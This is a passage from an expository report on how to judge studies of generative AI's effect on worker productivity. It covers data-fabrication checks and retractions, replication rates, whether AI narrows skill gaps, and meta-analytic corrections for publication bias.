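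Errors like these don't prove fraud. The text and the chart in Noy and Zhang's accepted paper also differ slightly on the rise in grades, but that is no reason to doubt that the experiment took place. Matching numbers don't prove that data are real, either. Toner-Rodgers wrote that scientists each made 7.8 log entries a week. At that rate, 1,018 scientists would make about 1.65 million entries over four years, which matches his total. Recalculation is much better at finding careless errors than carefully invented data.

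### Checks that need the raw data

An analyst with the individual records can run many more checks, the simplest of which is to look for duplicated rows. Two scientists may have the same age and degree, but they are unlikely to record the same hours on the same tasks for months. The order of the records and their timestamps can also reveal copied and pasted blocks.

The analyst can then check how often each value occurs. Real counts of work are usually uneven, as the pull requests at Microsoft were. Toner-Rodgers reported an average of 0.56 new materials per scientist per year. If discoveries came independently and at the same rate for everyone, about 57% of scientists would discover nothing in a given year, and the share would be higher if some scientists were much better than others. Invented records may lack these years without discoveries and the occasional extreme value.

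The last digits of detailed measurements can also suggest that someone made up the data. When amounts range widely, each last digit should occur about equally often, whereas people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits. But workers who round their time to the nearest quarter of an hour also produce uneven digits, so the analyst has to know how the company collected the data.

Shindel thought the published chart of how closely new materials resembled known ones looked borrowed. It was very similar to a chart in a study of new drugs that Toner-Rodgers had cited. Shindel argued that the pattern made sense for drugs but not for such a wide range of materials. The resemblance is suggestive, but nobody could tell whether the chart was genuine without examining the underlying structures.

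### What confidential company data prevents

Companies have good reasons to keep records of their staff and unreleased products private, but this means outsiders can't look for copied rows or repeat the analysis. They have to trust whoever saw the data, and in this case it isn't clear that anyone except the author had seen them.

Several arrangements would reduce that dependence without making the data public. A university could sign the agreement with the company directly, instead of accepting a copy from the student. The company could send the same file of records to two researchers. A journal could appoint someone to inspect the raw data under a confidentiality agreement. Dugan and Lahart report that MIT's economists have discussed checking the raw data behind graduate students' papers.

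An inspector can confirm that a data file produces the published results without knowing whether the file came from the company studied. Finding that out requires contacting the company independently. Even genuine company records may be incomplete, and a firm that sells AI has an interest in which records it releases.

Peer review might not have caught the problem. Referees usually assess the argument and the methods, and Shindel thinks the paper would have passed if it had attracted less attention. That can't be tested, but the journal had reportedly already invited Toner-Rodgers to revise and resubmit the paper.

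### A retracted study of ChatGPT and learning

A second case shows what outsiders can find when a paper displays its underlying numbers. In May 2025, the peer-reviewed journal *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* published a meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of 51 studies of students using ChatGPT. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with ChatGPT would score higher than about 81% of students without it.

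Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic challenged the result in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*, they recalculated the pooled effect from Wang and Fan's chart of each study's result. It should have been about 0.5, which would put the average student with ChatGPT above about 69% of students without it. Wang and Fan had also failed to weight the studies properly and had included one that had itself been retracted.

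Correcting the arithmetic doesn't make 0.5 a reliable estimate. In 33 of the studies, fewer than 35 students each used ChatGPT, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined the studies in this meta-analysis and in a similar one. Many gave the students with ChatGPT different teaching or practice from the control group, or didn't report enough detail to tell. So the benefit could have come from the teaching or practice instead of the chatbot.

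The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. The notice cited discrepancies in the analysis and did not accuse Wang and Fan of inventing data. They did not reply to the journal. The case concerns students, so it doesn't bear directly on workers' productivity, but anyone can apply the same test to a meta-analysis of workplace studies. If the pooled figure is far from the results of the largest and most precise studies on the chart, the authors should explain why.

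### How both papers kept spreading

Criticism reached far fewer people than the original claims. Testimony to the US Congress cited Toner-Rodgers's paper in November 2024, the month the paper appeared. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two later policy documents that referred to it, one from the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, on 27 March 2025 and one from the European Central Bank on 1 April.

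Both documents came out while MIT's confidential review was under way or had ended without an announcement. Acemoglu and Autor already had doubts, but outsiders had no way to know. Toner-Rodgers presented the work at a materials science workshop on 5 March. Confidentiality protects people from false accusations, but here it also left the public relying for more than three months on a study that its most prominent supporters no longer trusted. In their joint statement in May, Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out partly because the paper was affecting "projections about the effects of AI on science".

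Wang and Fan's paper reached a wider audience, with nearly half a million readers and more than 500 citations by the time it was retracted, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Wang and Fan suggested in their conclusion that governments could promote the use of ChatGPT in education, and educational technology companies shared the paper on social media. Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher in Finland, had criticised it within weeks of publication.

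A correction helps only if readers see it. MIT asked arXiv, the website that hosted Toner-Rodgers's paper, to mark it as withdrawn, but understood that only an author could request this, and Toner-Rodgers had not. The paper's suggested citation on IDEAS, an index of economics papers, ends with "revised May 2025", without explaining what happened. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blogger who had relied on the paper, did better by later putting a notice about MIT's statement at the top of the post.

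Chatbots may not warn readers either. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall, 2025) reports a test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini was asked to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. A newer model that searches the web may do better, but checking the publisher's page is still safer. For a working paper, searching for the title with the word "withdrawn" takes a few seconds. The main sources of any policy report or forecast need the same checks, because a report may stay online unchanged after one of its sources is discredited.

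### What the case implies about other studies

MIT's statement discredits one paper, and the estimates for call-centre agents, programmers and office workers described earlier do not use its data. The paper was about a specialised tool for designing materials, so its withdrawal changes little about what is known of chatbots and coding assistants. It mainly weakens the evidence on scientific research and on who benefits most. Toner-Rodgers had reported that the best scientists gained most, whereas in the call-centre study the least skilled agents did. The withdrawal removes that evidence about scientists, but it doesn't show that the least skilled scientists gain most.

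Some of the other studies are much easier to confirm. METR's first trial used open-source projects that anyone can inspect, and one of the developers, Domenic, wrote publicly about taking part. Cui and colleagues named Microsoft and Accenture, either of which could have objected if the experiments had never happened. The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban used GitHub activity, much of which is public. The call-centre study and He and colleagues' study of pull requests are harder for outsiders to verify because the companies are unnamed, although each had several authors. All of this makes it much less likely that the data were invented wholesale, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

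One exposed case doesn't show how common invented data are. Toner-Rodgers's paper attracted unusual scrutiny because its results were striking and its supporters were well known. A dull result from an obscure company might never prompt an email like Elkan's. It is therefore safer to give less weight to a single-author study of confidential data that no one else has confirmed, even when nothing in it looks wrong, and to avoid basing a forecast on it until someone has checked the source.

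## Which findings have been repeated

Even if its records are genuine, a study can be wrong because the researchers made a mistake or the result was a fluke. In a reproduction, researchers re-run the analysis on the study's own data, which can expose coding errors and missing steps. In a replication, they study the same question with new data, which can show whether the result was a fluke or held only for the original participants. In a robustness check, they keep the original data but change debatable choices, such as which people to leave out.

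A study that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. Rerunning a study's analysis on its original data can reproduce the results perfectly even if the data were invented. A replication can repeat the original's flaws. If graders reward smooth prose and miss false claims, a second experiment with the same kind of grading will find the same rise in quality.

### How often economics papers pass

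The Institute for Replication recruits researchers to re-examine published papers. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports the results for 110 papers, including 79 in economics. The researchers could reproduce 85% of the published results. When they changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable, 71% of the significant estimates in economics remained significant and in the same direction.

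Across both fields, the median estimate kept 99% of its original size, so a different analysis usually affected the certainty of a result more than its size. Estimates were least likely to stay significant when teams changed how they measured the outcome. Only 45% of the 96 estimates they tested this way did. The choice of measure also matters in research on AI. Cui and colleagues' estimate fell from 26% to 14% when output was measured in commits instead of pull requests.

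These rates are probably too optimistic for studies of AI and productivity. The papers came from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and the Institute's researchers describe their sample as a possible upper bound. More experienced teams also found fewer robust results. Lack of access to data and code seems to be the main obstacle to reproduction. *Scaling Reproducibility*, an AI-assisted check of political science papers, found that 94% were fully reproducible once both were accessible.

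*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to repeat positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For about 49% of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. In economics the figure was 42.5%, but with only 24 papers the 95% interval runs from roughly 23% to 62%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

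Before looking at the details of a study, a reader might give a statistically significant finding in economics about an even chance of reappearing in new data. The main effects in Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT experiment should be more likely to reappear because they are large and have p-values below 0.001. Differences in effect between groups of workers are often less likely to reappear, since each group's estimate uses only part of the sample.

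### A reproduction of ChatGPT experiments on creativity

*An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity* (Lee and Chung, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 helped people with problems such as choosing a gift for a teenager or designing a toy. Participants used ChatGPT, a web search or no help, and outside evaluators rated their ideas. Ideas produced with ChatGPT scored 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations higher.

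*A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of Lee and Chung's results by researchers working with the Institute for Replication. They ran the original code on the original data and obtained the published results for all six experiments. (Lee and Chung count five in their abstract.) The researchers found two minor coding errors and a typo in a table, none of which changed the conclusions. They then wrote their own code for the main analysis of two experiments, and the results matched again.

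The reproduction succeeded only because Lee and Chung had shared their code. They had not documented some data-cleaning steps or some rules for excluding participants, and they had provided no codebooks to explain the variables. With only the data and the article, another team might have got different numbers without knowing why.

Prochazka and colleagues also tested whether people who spent longer on a task with ChatGPT had better ideas. They found a correlation of −0.079 (p = 0.449) and concluded that human effort added nothing to ChatGPT's contribution. That conclusion is too strong, because the result is also consistent with a small benefit. The p-value implies about 94 participants, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.28 to 0.13. Time is also a poor measure of effort, because slow participants may have been distracted.

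In a separate re-analysis of the same data, *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch accept that ChatGPT improved the average idea but show that it made the ideas more alike, which the original ratings could not detect. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. When participants had to invent a toy from a fan and a brick, only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people working unaided. Several participants chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

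ChatGPT may still help a company that needs one good idea, but if fifty employees use it to come up with ideas, many of them could be nearly identical. The original data were sound, but measuring output differently changed their practical implications.

### Which productivity studies outsiders can check

Outsiders can re-analyse a study only if they can get its data. Access to data varies greatly among the leading productivity studies, partly because the most realistic ones use records that belong to employers.

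| Study | Source of the data | Scope for outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chung | Their own online experiments | Two other teams have re-analysed the data |
| METR's developer trials | Developers' reports and screen recordings | METR has published datasets, which Lijo and TFD used |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky; Bonabi and colleagues | GitHub activity, much of it public | Other teams can study the same ban |
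| Otis and colleagues, described below | Surveys of Kenyan entrepreneurs | The journal provides data files |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Chat records from an unnamed company | A full check needs the company's help |
| Cui and colleagues | Records from Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer | A full check needs the companies' help |
| Dillon and colleagues | Microsoft's software records from 66 firms | A full check needs Microsoft's help |
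| He and colleagues | Code records from an unnamed company | A full check needs the company's help |

Replication can partly make up for a lack of access. Researchers can test a similar assistant elsewhere without the call-centre company's permission, and any team that can pay participants and graders can repeat Noy and Zhang's experiment.

Later experiments support the direction of Noy and Zhang's results. In both general-population experiments described below, people with AI worked faster and got higher grades on text-based tasks. The size of the effects is much less consistent. Noy and Zhang found a time saving of 40%, while an Argentine experiment found savings of 9% and 15% in its two groups of participants.

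### The claim that AI helps weaker workers most

Several early studies reported larger gains for less skilled or less experienced workers. Noy and Zhang found this among professionals doing writing tasks, and Cui and colleagues found it among programmers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that quality rose by 43% for consultants who started in the lower half of performers and by 17% for those in the upper half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the least skilled call-centre agents gained most, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

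By May 2025, most of the relevant papers supported the claim, but far from all of them did. Coupé and Wu found 26 papers that reported who benefited most. In 16 of them, people with lower skills or less experience did. In six, the answer depended on the outcome measured, and in four, either high performers gained most or everyone gained about equally. The other 19 papers in their review had no result on the question.

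Counting studies this way gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. Some studies may show larger gains for weaker performers simply because of how they measure improvement. If AI raises everyone's grade by one point, someone who starts at 2 gains 50% and someone who starts at 5 gains 20%. People near the top of a grading scale also have little room to improve.

### A British experiment that found no levelling by education

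In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 British adults three tasks: improving a badly written email, assessing two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage (*No Great Equalizer*, 2023). The researchers encouraged about half of the participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to use it.

Encouraging people to use ChatGPT raised their grades by 0.41 to 0.92 standard deviations and cut the time they took on every task. People with and without degrees gained about equally, as did professionals and other workers. Younger people gained more. With ChatGPT, participants aged 35 or under scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale than those aged 51 or more, but they had little or no advantage without it.

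Haslberger and colleagues report that ChatGPT slightly reduced inequality within two of the tasks, but this depends on their measure, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). On the difficult passage, it fell from 50% to 46% while the average grade rose by 1.4 points. Since no grade could exceed 5, the control group's average was at most 3.6, so the average rose by at least 39%. The standard deviation therefore rose by more than a quarter. In grade points, people's results were further apart with ChatGPT, perhaps partly because some of those encouraged to use it did not.

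The experiment also has two weaknesses as a test of the original claim. It didn't measure how well each person did such tasks beforehand, so it compared broad groups instead of weak and strong performers. The sample was also meant to resemble the working-age population, but everyone in it already had a ChatGPT account. Only 16% of the people the polling company first asked had one, so the less educated participants may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

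### Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI adviser

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied the owners of 640 small and medium-sized Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. A randomly chosen group could consult an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, while the control group got a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed revenue and profits three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began.

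The adviser had no clear effect on average (0.05 standard deviations, interval −0.06 to 0.16). The researchers had planned in advance to compare businesses above and below the median in earlier performance. With the adviser, businesses below the median did worse by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.15), a fall of nearly 10% in revenue or profits. Those above it did better by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, though the interval for that estimate just includes zero. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.013).

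In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker entrepreneurs had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In the version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they instead attribute the gap to which pieces of advice people chose to follow. They find no sign that it came from differences in the questions people asked or the advice they received. Both versions report the gap, but the reason for it is still uncertain.

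### An Argentine experiment on education

For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 in late 2025. About 44% had no higher education or had completed less than half of a program. Participants read a report about an invented business and wrote an email to their boss that diagnosed a problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

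AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.83 in the more educated group. The gap between them shrank from 0.55 without AI to 0.14 with it, a 75% fall. That percentage is imprecise. The p-value for the remaining gap is 0.11, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.31, so AI may have closed the whole gap or less than half of it. But the difference in gains was significant at the 1% level, which is good evidence that the gap narrowed.

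AI didn't narrow every gap between less and more educated people. The less educated group saved about one minute on an 11-minute task, while the more educated group saved a minute and a half. When everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, less educated people who had used the assistant still scored 0.20 standard deviations below more educated people who had used it. The assistant narrowed the gap between the groups' emails much more than the gap in their understanding.

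### Task, tool or sample

The choice of model alone can't explain the disagreement, because the consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study and the Kenyan entrepreneurs both used GPT-4. The weaker consultants gained the most from it, while the weaker entrepreneurs did worse with it.

The sample matters partly because the studies define weakness differently. It can mean a low score on a similar task, little experience, little education or low profits, and a person can be weak in one sense and strong in another. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Their skill in questioning the AI and checking its answers predicted who gained, and those with little of this skill gained little or did worse. Neither university grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained.

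Cruces and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the British one because education made no difference to performance without AI in the British study, so there was no gap for AI to close. This explains only part of the conflict, because in that study's October 2023 draft, graduates did significantly better on the difficult passage and ChatGPT did not significantly narrow that gap.

How people gave the task to the AI may matter more. The Argentine researchers loaded the business report into the assistant in advance and gave people a short tutorial, so even a vague request could produce a good answer. British participants had to explain the tasks to ChatGPT themselves. In Argentina, 64% of those who used the assistant submitted an email containing a full copy of text it had written. When people can hand in the AI's answer, their own ability affects the result less, and the gaps between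 them shrink. The Kenyan entrepreneurs couldn't do this, because they had to choose which advice suited their business and carry it out.

This explanation fits most of the evidence, but no experiment has yet tested it by giving the same people both kinds of task. *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, by Benzell and Myers, offers a more general theory in which workers do some tasks themselves and delegate others. Whether AI narrows gaps then depends on how good the AI is and on whether people skilled at one task tend to be skilled at the others. As AI improves, inequality can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so even a replicated result may not hold for a later model.

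The evidence supports a limited claim: AI often narrows differences in the quality of work when people do the same task and the AI can do most of it. This doesn't show that AI reduces inequality between workers. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments hold the tasks fixed, whereas junior and senior staff usually do different work. Experiments also give AI to everyone in one group, but Imas observes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that outside experiments, higher-skilled and better-paid workers use it most.

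### Replication when the model has changed

Companies can alter or withdraw the AI models that researchers have studied, a problem that most social science doesn't have. If a team repeats a 2023 experiment with a 2026 model and gets a different result, the original result may have been wrong, or the newer model may have a different effect. A matching result is also ambiguous, because a better model could hide an error in the original estimate.

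Tyner and colleagues argue that no replication is exact. In their example, a team repeating a 2009 American study that asked people about President Obama could ask about him again or about the current president, depending on the original claim. Likewise, researchers need GPT-3.5 to test a claim about that model, but a claim about chatbots in general should also hold for newer ones.

The best solution is to test the original model and a current one in the same experiment, alongside a control group without AI. Merali's experiment with 13 models worked this way, so differences between models could not come from differences between studies. Suppose an original experiment found that AI cut task time by 40%, and a new team finds a 25% cut with the same model and 45% with a current one. The drop from 40% to 25% comes from the new participants, the setting or chance, and the newer model adds 20 percentage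 points. If the team had tested only the current model, the 45% result would have looked like a successful replication.

A fair replication would also keep the tasks, time limits, type of participant, pay, outcome measure and analysis the same. The control group needs the same rules but better monitoring, because far more people now use chatbots out of habit. Graders should mark old and new answers together without knowing which are which, in case standards have shifted. Most of Noy and Zhang's participants had never used ChatGPT in 2023. Researchers can't recreate that inexperience, but they can recruit some people who rarely use AI and report their results separately.

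If the original model is no longer available, nobody can fully separate the model's effect from the study's. Researchers can reduce this problem in future studies by recording the model's exact version, settings and instructions, and by including a model that anyone can download and keep. They should also save participants' answers, because the grader may be a model that becomes unavailable too. The British team graded with GPT-4 and the Argentine team with GPT-5-mini. Both teams checked a sample of the grades against human markers, and people could grade the rest if the answers are saved.

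## How to test for publication bias and pool the results

A finding that several teams have repeated may still partly reflect selective reporting. Journals may reject dull results, and researchers may not write them up or may report only the outcomes that worked. Analysts can't count the missing results directly, so they look for the pattern that selective reporting would leave in the published ones, usually as part of a meta-analysis.

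### The funnel plot

A funnel plot shows each estimate as a point, with effect size on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Precise estimates, mostly from large studies, gather near the true effect at the top, while imprecise ones scatter widely and about evenly on both sides of it at the bottom, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, the bottom left corner is empty and the average of the remaining points is too high.

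Suppose AI really raises output by 10%, and researchers publish only estimates that are positive and statistically significant. A study with a standard error of 2 percentage points needs an estimate of at least 3.9% to be published. Nearly all such studies meet that threshold, so their published average is about 10%. A study with a standard error of 10 points needs an estimate of at least 19.6%. Only about one in six meets that threshold, and the average estimate among those is 25%.

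A funnel plot can be lopsided even when no studies are missing, because small studies may have larger true effects. For example, a team that can afford only 30 participants may give them a short task that suits AI.

### PET and PEESE

Two regressions turn the funnel plot into a corrected estimate. The precision-effect test (PET) relates each estimate to its standard error (SE), and the precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE) relates it to the square of the standard error:

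PET: estimate = *a* + *b* × SE + error

PEESE: estimate = *a* + *b* × SE² + error

In both, *a* is the predicted result of a perfectly precise study, one with a standard error of zero. Selective reporting should barely affect such a study, so *a* serves as the corrected average. A positive *b* means that less precise studies report larger effects. Egger's test checks whether *b* differs from zero in PET. Analysts usually weight each estimate by 1/SE², as Cui and colleagues did with their three companies.

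*Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* explains that PET is correct when there is no true effect, and that PEESE is the better approximation when there is one. The example above shows why.

| Standard error | Average published estimate if the true effect is zero | Average published estimate if the true effect is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| 5 points | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| 10 points | 23.4% | 24.9% |

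If the true effect is zero, the published average is 2.34 times the standard error, so plotting it against the standard error gives a straight line through zero. PET then correctly gives an estimate of zero, while PEESE gives 4.1%. If the true effect is 10%, the bias is negligible in precise studies but grows quickly as the standard error increases, so the points follow a curve. PEESE then gives 9.4%, which is closer to the true effect than PET's 6.5%.

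Analysts don't know in advance whether there is a true effect, so they use PET to choose which estimate to report. Hong and Reed (2020) describe the rule in *Using Monte Carlo experiments to select meta-analytic estimators*. The analyst fits PET and tests whether *a* is above zero. If the test can't rule out zero, the analyst keeps the PET estimate, and if it can, the analyst switches to PEESE. Because of this switch, a tiny change in the data can change the answer a lot. Hong and Reed compared 11 ways of pooling results in 1,620 simulated situations and found that none was best in all of them. How well each one worked depended partly on the number of estimates and on how much the true effects varied.

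### How Coupé and Wu pooled 45 studies

Coupé and Wu collected 45 studies of generative AI at work that had appeared by early 2025. Judging by the abstracts, 31 found that AI improved productivity, 12 had mixed results and two found no significant effect. They could calculate percentage changes from 41 of the studies, which gave them 1,161 estimates.

The 20 abstracts that gave a percentage averaged about 33%, while all 1,161 estimates averaged 26%. The gap could mean that researchers put their best results in the abstract, but it depends heavily on which studies are in the sample. In Coupé and Wu's earlier version, which had 34 studies, the 12 abstracts that gave a percentage averaged 23.2% and all the estimates averaged 22.9%. If those 12 figures didn't change, the eight abstracts added later must have averaged about 48%.

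The 26% average is a poor summary because a few very large estimates pull it up; the median is 14.7%. A simple average also gives a study with 100 estimates 100 times the weight of a study with one. Coupé and Wu therefore compared several ways of weighting the data.

A fixed-effect model assumes that every study measures the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. It weights each estimate by 1/SE², so an estimate with a standard error of 1 point counts 100 times as much as one with a standard error of 10. A random-effects model allows the true effects to differ and weights each estimate by 1/(SE² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If τ is 20 points, the precise estimate counts only 1.25 times as much as the imprecise one. Three-level models also account for the fact that estimates from the same study tend to be similar. Coupé and Wu preferred a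 version in which the chance errors within a study are correlated too.

| Model | No correction | PET | PEESE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Fixed-effect | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Random-effects | 18.9% | 7.3% | 17.7% |
| Three-level | 20.4% | 8.2% | 18.9% |
| Three-level with correlated errors (preferred) | 16.7% | 7.4% | 16.7% |

The fixed-effect model gives 1.5% because a few extremely precise estimates outweigh all the others. Coupé and Wu reject this figure because studies of poultry farmers, programmers and short-story writers can't all be measuring the same effect. The other models give 17% to 26% before correction for publication bias.

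### Is the answer 17% or 7%?

Coupé and Wu settle on 17% by following the rule. In their preferred model, PET gives 7.4% with a standard error of 2.8 points. This is significantly above zero, so they move on to PEESE, where the squared standard error has no significant effect and the estimate returns to 16.7%. They conclude that there is little evidence that publication bias is a major factor in this literature.

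There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. PET found a strong and highly significant link between estimates and standard errors. An estimate with a standard error of 10 points was about 15 points higher than a perfectly precise one would be. The link remained under PEESE, which fitted a curve that describes the data less well. Coupé and Wu chose between weighting models with the Akaike Information Criterion, a measure of fit on which lower scores are better. On the same criterion, PET scores −71 and PEESE scores 10, so PET's estimate of 7.4% is preferable.

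The rule also gives unstable answers here. In the random-effects model, PET's estimate is 1.92 standard errors above zero. That isn't significant in the usual two-sided test, so the rule would give 7.3%. It is significant in the one-sided test that Hong and Reed use, which would change the answer to 17.7%. PET's estimate also fell from 10.5% in the earlier version of the paper to 7.4%, while PEESE's stayed at 16.7%.

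But 7.4% may be too low, because Coupé and Wu's use of percentages can make the funnel lopsided even when no studies are missing. Coupé and Wu divide each effect and its standard error by the average outcome without AI. Two studies might both find a rise of 0.1 units with a standard error of 0.04. If workers without AI produce 1 unit in the first study and 0.2 units in the second, the results become 10% with a standard error of 4 points and 50% with a standard error of 20 points. The larger percentage has the larger standard error, and PET would treat the difference as bias. *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020) found that PET and PEESE correct too much when effects and standard errors rise together for reasons other than selective publication.

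Large differences between true effects can also make these corrections unreliable. *An updated meta-analysis of the ego depletion effect*, which examines the theory that self-control runs out with use, reports a pooled effect of 0.38 standard deviations. PEESE reduced the estimate to 0.05, and PET reduced it to −0.18. The paper warns that neither correction is accurate when true effects vary this much. True effects vary even more in Coupé and Wu's data.

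The 17% figure is in effect uncorrected for publication bias, and the correction that produces the 7% figure probably removes some real differences along with the bias. Neither is clearly right, so anyone who uses a pooled figure in a forecast should try both.

### Measuring the link as a correlation

Coupé and Wu repeated the analysis with partial correlations, which measure how closely AI use and the outcome move together once other recorded factors are held constant. An analyst can calculate one from any study's t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) and its degrees of freedom (roughly the sample size):

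*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + degrees of freedom)

Calculating a partial correlation doesn't require the average outcome without AI, so Coupé and Wu could use 1,934 estimates. They then converted each correlation with a formula called Fisher's z, which barely changes small values. As Stanley, Cala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?*, the variance of Fisher's z depends only on sample size, so a low starting level can't inflate both the effect and its standard error, as it can when effects are measured as percentages.

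On this scale, the three-level model shows little sign of publication bias. The average effect is 0.109 before correction and 0.093 with PET, and the effects are not significantly related to their standard errors. This fits the idea that using percentages caused part of the lopsidedness.

The simpler models give a different result from the three-level model. In the random-effects model, PET cuts the average from 0.063 to 0.012, and effects are strongly related to their standard errors. The three-level model allows each study its own typical effect. If small studies report larger effects throughout, the model can capture this as a difference between studies rather than a relationship with the standard error. It may therefore miss bias that affects whether a whole paper is published.

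Converting estimates to Fisher's z did not reduce publication bias either when Stanley and colleagues applied competing methods to 172 economics meta-analyses with 63,730 estimates. They favour methods that give large studies more weight. One of these always produces the same average as the fixed-effect model, which is 0.007, or almost zero, in Coupé and Wu's data. That average depends on a few very large datasets, so it isn't a good guide to typical workplaces, but it shows how much the choice of weights matters.

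A correlation is also hard to use in practice. A correlation of 0.109 means that AI use accounts for about 1% of the variation in the outcome, which could reflect a small gain in work where output varies little or a large gain where it varies a lot. Because correlations have no units, analysts can pool outcomes that don't belong together. *Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market* combined 371 estimates of AI's links with employment, wages, productivity and other outcomes, and found neither publication bias nor a significant overall effect. A rise in productivity and a fall in employment could cancel out in that average.

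### What an average means when effects differ

Among Coupé and Wu's percentage estimates, 99.9% of the variation comes from heterogeneity, meaning differences in the true effects. This share, called I², doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are. If every study were extremely precise, I² would be close to 100% even if the true effects ranged only from 16% to 18%. But the estimates here range from large losses to large gains, and chance explains almost none of that variation.

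The 17% is therefore an average over whatever researchers happened to study. Thirteen of the studies were about programming, far more than programmers' share of all jobs would justify, and 23 tested ChatGPT. A different mix of tasks would have changed the average even if AI's effect on each task were the same.

The figure also combines different kinds of improvement. With other features held at their averages, measures of quantity such as speed rose by 22.5% and measures of quality by 8.0%. Neither the quality gain nor the gap between the two was statistically significant. Coupé and Wu don't describe converting time saved into output per hour, so a 40% time saving, which is equivalent to a 67% rise in output per hour, may have entered the average as 40%.

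A manager needs to know the likely effect in one particular workplace, and a prediction interval shows where that effect is likely to fall. It includes both the uncertainty about the average and the differences between true effects. The confidence interval around the 16.7% average, about 11% to 22%, includes only the uncertainty about the average. A prediction interval can be much wider, as the research on programmers shows.

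### Programming in the laboratory and at work

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, by Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, pooled 16 estimates from the 14 programming studies described at the start. It measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The pooled effect was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI would do better than 63% of those without it.

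Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 0.22, so the standard deviation is 0.47 and the prediction interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 1.3. If these figures are right, AI would reduce productivity in about a quarter of settings, even though its average effect is positive.

The setting explained about 36% of the differences.

| Group of estimates | Number | Pooled effect (g) | Share of programmers without AI whom the average programmer with AI would beat |
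|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | 77% |
| Inside companies | 4 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Lower risk of bias | 6 | 0.08 | 53% |
| Higher risk of bias | 10 | 0.50 | 69% |

The risk-of-bias ratings reflect weaknesses in how researchers ran a study, such as participants not following instructions. Studies with more weaknesses reported larger effects, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.089). This difference also can't be separated from the effect of the setting, because Maier and colleagues rated all seven laboratory studies as high risk, and the lower-risk group contains only studies of companies and open-source projects. Laboratory results may be larger because the studies were weaker, because the tasks suited AI, or both.

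Some of the gap between laboratory and workplace results may arise because g divides the effect by the standard deviation. Suppose tasks take an hour on average and AI saves 12 minutes per task, both in a laboratory and at a company. In the laboratory everyone does the same exercise, and the standard deviation is 15 minutes, so g is 0.8. At the company, tasks take anything from minutes to days, and the standard deviation is two hours, so the same saving gives a g of 0.1.

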